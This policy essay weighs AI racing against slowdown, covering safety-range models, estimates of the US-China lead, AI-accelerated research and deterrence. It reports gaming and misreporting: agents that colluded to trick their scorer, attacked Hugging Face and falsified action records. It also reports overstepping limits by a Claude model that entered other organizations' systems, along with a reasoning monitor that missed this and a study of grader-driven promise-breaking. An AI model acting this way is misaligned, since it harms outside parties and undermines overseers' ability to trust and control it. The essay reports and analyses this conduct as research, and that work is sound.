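In their case against racing, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use Carlsmith's simple model of what developers need time for. A developer's "safety range" is the highest level of capability it can safely develop or deploy. Its "capability frontier" is the highest level it has reached. The developer is safe as long as the safety range stays ahead of the frontier. Safety research extends the range, risk evaluation tracks the distance between the two, and "capability restraint" is the ability to stop or slow the frontier when it is about to overtake the range.

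For example, suppose the frontier is at level 5 and rises two levels a year, while the safety range is at level 6 and rises one. The frontier catches up with the safety range after one year, at level 7. If the developer halts the frontier for a year and then resumes its old speed, the frontier catches up after three years, at level 9. If the developer permanently halves its speed, the frontier never catches up.

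This is why Carlsmith thinks it misleading to imagine a single pause that solves the problem, after which the race resumes as before. He prefers that developers hold back at each new level of capability until they meet the safety standard for the next one. Whether they could meet such a standard soon enough depends on how hard alignment is.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes much safety research less useful because it removes the option of stopping. A lot of that research consists of tests for dangerous capabilities or hidden goals, and a bad result is of little use to a company that will release the model anyway. Methods of keeping an untrustworthy AI system in check also become less useful, because most researchers expect them to work only up to a certain level of capability, and a racing company would not stop there.

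### Does alignment research need frontier models?

In the numerical example, slowing the frontier did not change the safety range. Advocates of racing can object that slowing the frontier would also slow safety research, because alignment research depends on powerful models and findings about weak ones may not carry over. If halving the speed of the frontier also halved the speed of safety research, a slowdown would gain nothing.

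Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that faster progress leaves less time to study each model. If development runs twice as fast, a model that researchers could have studied for a year is out of date after six months, so they reach each level of capability having done less safety work. A race also pulls staff and computing power away from safety. And some necessary work, such as passing laws or negotiating with a rival government, doesn't speed up much when AI development does.

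The reply assumes that a month of research is worth about the same whichever model the researchers have. If a stronger AI system could do in a month what a weaker one does in a year, time would be worth more later, and developers should press ahead before they slow down. That would be a good reason to choose carefully when to slow down, but far from enough reason never to do it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks now is the right time to slow down. He says that slowing down made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people much. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach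 critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gan comments that this is a reason for optimism but not a number that a regulator can rely on.

Amodei argues that safety research depends on frontier models. He has a commercial interest in believing this, since his company sells them, but the argument has some force because the models of 2023 could not have produced the failures that investigators studied in 2026.

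In the main scenario of Gan's model, a 12-month pause works best at the very start, and it cuts the risk from 75% to 15% if the developer moves its research computing power into safety. The best starting date stays the same even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. It moves substantially, to just after the ninth month, only if half of the early knowledge also stops being useful. Even then, waiting for stronger models lowers the remaining risk only from 30% to 27%.

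At the usual level of safety research, an extra month of delay does more harm than good from about month 16 of the 18, because by then a dangerous model is already running and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

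OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. They mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them, often on tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The agents realized that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, though METR saw only small-scale tests of this. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

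The investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. More importantly for the break-even point, their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behavior arose in training or how developers could correct it. So the investigation is good evidence that a leading developer's agents were misaligned, but it doesn't show how much having more time would help.

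An assessment Anthropic published in September provides a little more evidence. It covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Researchers then reran the models from various points in three of the incidents, sometimes after editing the evidence the models saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real did little to change the behavior of one model, Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

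People who think alignment is tractable can point to later results. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. More alignment training also reduced biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept out of the training. These gains came without any industry-wide slowdown, which gives some support to the view that alignment improves as AI capabilities advance.

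The same assessment also supports pessimism. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and its researchers found no definitive root cause. One of its newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about how well the 30% figure predicts real-world behavior.

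### Can good test results be trusted?

A model might behave well because it has the goals its developers intended, or because it has learned to do whatever is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its output. The two kinds of model act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The team, from OpenAI and the research organization Apollo Research, used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from one run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well.

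They made two copies of each snapshot and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents claimed the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task. The copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

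| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

So the late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted, more than the early one's did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, reports a similar pattern on a test about falsifying regulatory reports. The researchers also tried the method on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. On a question of coding style, this version shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified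 model.

These snapshots had no safety training, so the result doesn't show that the models people use try equally hard to please a grader. But it does make falling rates of misbehavior harder to interpret. A drop from 80% to 30% could mean a model has become better behaved, or that it has become better at working out what a test rewards. Højmark and colleagues think the tendency to please graders may be hard to train away, since further training might only update the model's beliefs about what graders want. But their method is itself the kind of useful alignment research on a recent model that Amodei wants more time for.

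### What would each side expect to see?

Amodei is fairly optimistic, since he thinks a year or two of work would greatly reduce the risk. Dean Ball is even more optimistic and expects moderate prudence to be enough. Mowshowitz replies that Ball expects superintelligence to be less powerful than Mowshowitz does, and that if Ball is wrong, a modest effort probably won't be enough. Drake Thomas is much more worried than Ball, but he has a list of things he would do if development were slower, including better interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), outside audits and automated alignment research.

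Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at the other end. Carlsmith reports that they think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They would use a halt to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Carlsmith expects biological methods to take more than a decade, which puts their view in the bottom row of the table of difficulties, where only a very long halt helps. He accepts that alignment may well be hard, but he disagrees with them because he thinks it plausible enough that developers could build AIs that do alignment research safely and effectively.

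If the optimists are right, a fix for one failure should also work in untested situations, and serious misbehavior should become rarer even as models become more capable. If the pessimists are right, models should do well on tests and then fail in new ways, and their good behavior should depend increasingly on whether a situation looks like a test. Anthropic's newer models fit the first pattern, and the late o3 snapshot fits the second.

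Neither finding settles much about superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that we can't have decisive evidence about how hard very capable AI is to align until it exists. Yudkowsky and Soares could still be right even after a long run of well-behaved weaker models, which makes their view hard to test.

Some tests could narrow the dispute sooner. Researchers could apply Højmark and colleagues' method to the same model before and after safety training, to see whether training reduces the model's sensitivity to graders or only its bad behavior in tests. METR has also agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four Claude incidents independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

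The evidence from 2026 makes it less likely that alignment is easy. Despite their preparations, two leading developers ran into serious misbehavior in models that were already good enough to attack real companies. But we can't yet tell from this evidence whether a few more years would solve the problem.

Someone unsure whether alignment is "easy" or "solvable with a few more years" can still use the earlier table. With *m* at 0.9, racing gains 0.06 if alignment is easy and loses 0.31 if it needs more time, so racing is the better bet only if the easy case is more than five times as likely as the other. With *m* at 0.6, racing gains 0.36 in the easy case and loses 0.04 in the other, so it is the better bet even if the easy case has only a little over a 10% chance.

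## How big is the lead, and would it survive a slowdown?

If rivals don't slow down too, Amodei's extra year or two of alignment work has to come out of a developer's lead. People in AI policy call this "burning a lead".

A leader that is seven months ahead can halt for seven months before its rival draws level. It could instead work at half speed for 14 months, making seven months' worth of progress while the rival makes 14. Either way, it reaches later levels of capability seven months later than it would have at full speed. That is the longest delay a seven-month lead allows, however the slowdown is spread out, if the rival keeps up its pace and the leader is unwilling to fall behind.

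### Three different leads

A company that slows down alone has to worry about every other company, including its American competitors. If all the American companies slow down together, their lead over China is the one that counts. In both cases, companies also have to consider open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmark results into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table shows the best model from each of seven developers in Epoch's data as of September 1, 2026, with the gap converted to months at that rate.

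| Developer | Best model | Score | Behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 points (under a month) |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 points (4 months) |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 points (5 months) |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 points (5 months) |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 points (5 months) |
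| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 points (6 months) |

Most of these scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so the order below second place means little. Anthropic and OpenAI were practically level, and still were in November. Epoch's newsletter of November 11 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, and six days later Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Neither company could have halted for even a month without risking its place. That helps explain why Amodei commits Anthropic to taking only one step alone, which is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Limits on the pace of progress come in his second step, which AI companies in democratic countries would take together.

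The lead over China is longer. According to Epoch AI's data, which run to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The 2026 figures are at the low end of that range. Kimi K3 came out on July 16 with a score that an American model had first passed on March 5, a little over four months earlier. It also did about as well as the best models from Google, xAI and Meta, so only two American companies were ahead of it at that point.

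Some reports put the two countries closer together than this. Caixin Global (2026) reported a finding from Stanford's AI Index that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart, which it described as near parity. But a small percentage gap can still mean a lag of months. On Epoch's scale, Kimi K3 was only about 3% behind Claude Fable 5, or roughly four months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest figures for open-weight models, using an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. On December 3 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 points, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap widens between releases, since Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November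 4. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) likewise describes a gap that resets with every release cycle. On a different Artificial Analysis index, the best open model was three points behind in September. By December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind, though Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in that index.

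The measured gap depends at least as much on the choice of tests as on the date. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests. If so, the longer estimate is more accurate.

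The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the lead over China and the lead over open-weight models are now nearly the same length. They matter for different reasons, because a government can at least negotiate with China about future models, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The shorter period Amodei has in mind is a year, which is longer than either the seven-month or the four-month estimate of the American lead. He writes that coordinated pacing would provide the time without sacrificing that lead. If the public estimates are right, American companies can't get a full year that way unless China slows down too.

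### What the public figures miss

The real lead might well be longer than these figures suggest, because they all date a capability from the day a company released it. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose an American company tests a finished model for three months before release, while a Chinese company releases its models at once. A real lead of seven months then looks like four. If Chinese companies are the ones holding models back, the figures overstate the lead instead. A slowdown that mainly meant longer testing would shrink the public gap even if the real one stayed the same, so the public figures would be a poor guide to whether the slowdown was reducing the American lead.

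Releases also come in jumps, so the lead in months depends on how it is measured, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Kimi K3's score falls between those of two American models, released on February 5 and March 5. Kimi K3 is 133 days behind if we count from the later model and 161 if we count from the earlier one. Epoch's fitted trend line, the kind of method scaling01 prefers, gives about 156 days.

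The conversion between points and months is also imprecise. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. The difference is partly because the frontier rose unusually fast last winter and spring.

### A lead when progress speeds up

If progress speeds up, a lead that stays the same in months grows in capability. At 14 points a year, a seven-month lead is about 8 points. If progress doubles to 28 points a year and China still reaches each level seven months after the United States, the lead becomes about 16 points.

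The time the leader can halt before the rival catches up equals the gap divided by the rival's speed, so it matters which side speeds up. The next table starts with a gap of 8 points and both sides moving at 14 points a year, and shows the position one year later.

| What happens during the year | Gap at the end | How long the leader could then halt before the rival draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side speeds up | 8 points | 7 months |
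| Both double their speed at once | 8 points | 3.5 months |
| The leader doubles its speed, and the rival does so seven months later | 16 points | 7 months |
| Only the leader doubles its speed | 22 points | 19 months |

The bottom row is an argument for racing now and slowing down later. A year of one-sided acceleration would turn a lead that is too short for Amodei's purposes into one that is long enough. But the leader gains 28 points in that year, as much as in two ordinary years, and might build the dangerous models before it slows down. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. If both sides speed up at once, waiting halves the time that the lead provides.

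### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Amodei says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping build the next generation of AI. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own version of Epoch's index. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

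In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR also observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

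By contrast, Google DeepMind had reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment. Its position may have shifted since then. In late November, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

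Both reports could be right if Anthropic gets more out of its AI researchers than Google does. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If Anthropic alone had doubled its speed, it should have been pulling away from OpenAI by November, but it wasn't.

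Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch was more skeptical in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026). He said in September that what OpenAI and Anthropic had published was not very strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration. He was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding tool, was doubling every month, but some of the increase could come from work they had previously done in ChatGPT. METR's assessment came out six weeks later and drew on internal data that Denain didn't have. Epoch's index now also slightly supports METR's assessment. Its trend line, extended to mid-November, predicts a top score of 168, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the upper edge of the 90% range of about 164 to 174.

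Some acceleration at the leading American companies therefore looks likely, though a doubling is less certain. There is no comparable study of a Chinese company, so we can't tell which row of the table applies.

### What widens a lead and what narrows it

AI that does AI research runs on chips, so a country with more computing power can run more of these AI researchers as well as train larger models. That would favor the United States. If research has diminishing returns, the advantage shrinks, because the leader is working on harder problems while the follower is still on the easier ones.

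Theft can close a gap much faster. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a copy and enough chips can run the model. A thief who took the weights of the best American model would immediately have an equally good model, but might not learn how to train the next one.

A follower can also imitate a model without stealing it. In distillation, a company asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. US agencies have accused six Chinese AI companies of training on American models, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Analysts told Osmonbekov that this wasn't the only reason the gap had narrowed, and that the Chinese labs had also become more efficient. Ideas also spread through published papers and researchers who change employers.

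Whether a lead would survive a slowdown depends heavily on which explanation is right. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people should ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, including through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. They focus on distillation because its effect is plausibly large and American companies could do something about it.

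Suppose that American companies halt for a year with a seven-month lead, and that half of a Chinese company's speed comes from copying American models (nobody knows the real share). If the copying continues, the Chinese company catches up after seven months. It then has nothing better to copy, so it continues at half speed and ends the year two and a half months ahead. If the American companies cut off the copying on the first day, the Chinese company makes only six months of progress and ends the year one month behind. In this example, better security could let the American companies halt for a year and still be ahead, but only if the Chinese company depends on copying that much. If its gains come from its own efficiency, it ends the year five months ahead regardless of American security.

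### Alexander's estimate of what safety rules cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how far safety rules would set the United States back in that race. He says America has ten times as much computing power as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years.

He then estimated the cost of complying with the two AI safety bills most discussed over the previous year, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The bills mostly required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test models for dangerous capabilities and report the results. METR and Apollo Research did similar testing on annual budgets that he guessed were $5 million and $15 million. He assumed a large company would spend $25 million to do the same, about a thousandth of the cost of training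 a model like GPT-6, which he put at $25 billion or more. People at AI labs told him that the true figure, including staff and delay, might be ten times higher, or 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these costs would reduce the American advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, that loss comes to between three and six days. Selling China advanced chips would shrink the lead far more. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that large sales could cut the American advantage in computing power to about twofold. By the same conversion, that would leave a lead of only four to seven months.

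The conversion looks too generous, since Chinese models were four to seven months behind on Epoch's index, not one to two years. Alexander himself says that most advances spread quickly to the other country or get stolen. The advantage in computing power may also have shrunk since he wrote, now that Nvidia can sell H200 chips to China. But correcting the conversion strengthens his main point, because if tenfold computing power gives a lead of only seven months, a 2% cost reduces that lead by less than two days.

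A bigger weakness is that he expresses the cost as a share of the training budget, although the people he asked expected much of it to be complexity and delay. Suppose a company needs four months to build each new model, and a rule requires a month of testing before it starts the next. Its pace falls by a fifth, and a four-month lead is gone after 20 months. If the company can build the next model while it tests the last one, the rule delays each release by a month but doesn't slow development. This second case is much closer to what Alexander had in mind.

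He also thinks safety rules might help the United States stay ahead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect their model weights, which should make theft harder. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle.

Alexander's estimate doesn't cover a real slowdown. He leaves out a pause because most people who want one want China to pause too. He expected that rules strict enough to slow American AI substantially might arrive when China had solved its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s. But by September 2026, the heads of several leading American companies were asking for a slowdown. Suppose the United States gave up a year of progress on its own. On Alexander's conversion, if a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth two years, that would be like cutting the advantage from tenfold to about threefold. If tenfold is worth only one year, it would be like losing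 the whole advantage. His estimate is a good reply to people who say that testing and disclosure rules would lose the race, but it doesn't support a year-long slowdown by the United States alone.

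## Would the first country to build AGI be able to dominate the others?

A lead of a few months matters much more if the country that builds AGI first can then dictate terms to the rest. Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is a high bar, because it has to make complete world domination possible. Mateusz thinks a country that was sure to win a world war, but only after heavy losses of its own, would not have such an advantage.

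### The steps from a better model to domination

1. **Research:** The leader's AI speeds up AI research and then other sciences, until the leader is years ahead in technology.
2. **Weapons:** The AI designs weapons or methods of attack that rivals can't counter.
3. **Production:** The leader builds the weapons in large numbers, and its armed forces learn to use them.
4. **Nuclear forces:** The leader stops nuclear-armed rivals from retaliating.
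5. **Will:** The leader's government decides to use its advantage, and the other countries submit.

If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding after the earlier ones succeeded, the whole chain would succeed about a third of the time. How much each step matters depends on the route to dominance. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* distinguishes a "wonder weapon" that overwhelms every enemy system from a surge in scientific and industrial output. A cyberattack that disarmed a rival might need little production, while an industrial surge consists mostly of production.

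### The case for a decisive advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a lot depends on how quickly AI goes from human level to superintelligence. If the transition takes days or weeks, the front-runner will probably complete it before any other project begins it, but if it takes decades, several projects are likely to stay close together.

The usual reason to expect the fast version is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. At ten times the speed, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at today's rate.

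Aschenbrenner expects those who have superintelligence to "wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). According to Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), he thinks this dominance would extend to nuclear powers, because AI-run sensors would find their weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones would disable them.

### Where the chain could break

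Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the leader would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. They imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. A country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. The leader would therefore need to be many levels ahead, and rivals could prevent that by stealing its models. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, only the top level reliably stops a determined, well-resourced state, and AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. An intelligence explosion could still open a wide gap, but it would also increase the risk of losing control of the AI, which would leave no country with the advantage.

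Production takes time too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe (2023), who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and concluded that a country is unlikely to turn AI advances quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and a better model doesn't immediately supply them. The political scientist James Fearon argues in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even if AI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people with often conflicting interests would still have to build factories and make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones.

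History may be a poor guide here because AI, unlike electricity, might be able to design its own factories. If AI can run robots that build more robots, production could speed up along with research. But the leading country would still have to build the first generation of those robots in existing factories, which could give rivals time to respond.

The last step is the will to dominate, which is easy to overlook. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it neither conquered the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building a bomb. Mateusz adds the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger but failed to impose the government or outcome it wanted. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose people have stone-age technology and have resisted most attempts at contact, often violently.

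These cases show that superior weapons don't guarantee obedience by morally acceptable means, but a ruthless state might still succeed. North Sentinel is also a weak example because outsiders have little to gain there, as Mateusz partly concedes. AI could also make occupation cheaper if machines did the work of soldiers and police.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A country with a secure "second strike" can retaliate even after a nuclear attack. Fearon argues that this ability matters more than the size of the country's army or economy. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. To remove this protection, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroys essentially all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against the ones that remain.

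A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same moment. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 60 targets, and the failures were independent, it would destroy all 60 only about 55% of the time. A breakthrough that exposed every submarine would improve all of those odds together, but the attacker couldn't test the full operation before risking retaliation against its cities. The defender can also add decoys. Hacking doesn't avoid the problem, because defenders can disconnect their launch systems from outside networks, and an attack that disabled those systems would probably work only temporarily.

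Even a perfect missile defense wouldn't stop nuclear weapons that arrive by other means. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge volumes of drugs across borders, and a state might bring in small nuclear devices the same way. It could also release underwater drones near ports. Russia's worries about American missile defense appear to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo.

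Goldstein and Salib are less certain than Fearon that deterrence would survive, but they also doubt Aschenbrenner's scenario, because nuclear weapons use old and fairly simple technology and physics limits how far away a submarine can be heard through churning seawater. They worry more about what frightened states would do to protect their arsenals. A government might let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone keeps canceling it. So deterrence might survive AGI while accidental nuclear war became more likely.

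Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon is too quick to set superintelligence aside on the grounds that nobody can define it well, since a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. This criticism is fair if the leader is decades ahead in technology, but weaker if the lead is only a few years, because Fearon's countermeasures mostly use existing technology and the attacker still has to build its new weapons. The defender has to start in time, however, and Fearon acknowledges that politics and bureaucracy affect how quickly it would react.

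His argument also applies only to countries with nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. Others could be in serious trouble. Even nuclear powers can deter attacks only on interests important enough to make their threats believable. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if the United States lost the race but kept its deterrent, it could still defend its own territory, though it might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

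### Why the belief matters even if it is false

A government that expects a rival to dominate it has a reason to attack before the rival's AI is ready. Karl Mueller, who contributed to the same volume as Fearon, calls this preventive attack. He argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more to their decision than how close anyone is to building it.

Suppose a government treats domination and nuclear war as equally bad. It thinks attacking its rival's data centers would have a 20% chance of causing a nuclear war and, if no war followed, a 50% chance of stopping the rival's project. If the government puts its chance of being dominated without an attack at 60%, attacking lowers the total risk from 60% to 44%. If it puts that chance at 20%, attacking raises the total risk from 20% to 28%. The government attacks if its estimate is above one-third, whether or not AGI could give the rival such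 power.

Nobody knows whether China expects that an American monopoly on superintelligence would remove the Communist Party from power or end China's status as a great power. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats this as the first premise to settle.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to think that preventive war is unlikely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack may not end the rival's program, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States lead and then copy its advances. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state would be more willing to take such a risk if it could see a rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also warn that mistaken fears of a first strike could make both sides quicker to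 fire in a crisis.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman turn this danger into an argument against racing. They assume that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. For that to be true, it would have to increase military power suddenly, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrents. But if governments know that superintelligence would be decisive, China and the United States have equal reason to fear each other's projects.

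That leaves the United States with a dilemma. If Chinese spies can steal the project's models and research, China keeps up. If security is good enough to stop them, China may decide it has to attack. Very tight security would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, making it easier to destroy.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war:

- **China doesn't realize what superintelligence could do.** In that case it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
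- **The United States hides its progress.** This would be hard, because the project would need a great deal of electricity, construction and equipment.
- **China thinks it has a good chance of winning.** The race would then have to be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

They also argue that a sudden jump in capability would leave developers the least time to learn how to control the system. A system able to defeat the world's armies would be just as dangerous to the country that built it if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens.

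This argument has a gap, because a government might take superintelligence seriously enough to try to build it but not seriously enough to risk nuclear war. The reasons Rendall and colleagues give for doubting preventive war make this position quite plausible. If China holds it, the United States could face a real competitor without facing an attack.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which building superintelligence is rational for a state that puts survival first. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of the system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers both equally bad, so it builds. The example leaves out the chance that building provokes a disastrous war. If we add that risk and count war as equally bad, not building becomes the better choice once the chance of war exceeds about 11%, so the case for racing can fail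 even if war is unlikely.

### Threatening sabotage instead of racing

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose using the fear of domination to prevent a race. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Each power threatens to sabotage any project that could give a rival control of the world, or that could escape the rival's control. A power could start by secretly degrading training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers only as a last resort. If each power expects this response, it won't try to build superintelligence alone.

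The most common objection is about red lines. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development, unlike a nuclear attack, has no obvious moment to respond to. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat to respond if someone crosses it. It concludes that the proposal doesn't yet meet these conditions.

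Hidden progress is a related problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better algorithms and chips don't depend on one large data center, so sabotage might delay dangerous AI without stopping it. A government might also bomb a site because it mistakenly believes its rival is training a powerful model there. And if companies learn to protect themselves from hackers and saboteurs, missiles could be the only threat left. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) presents the idea as an example of hype about military AI.

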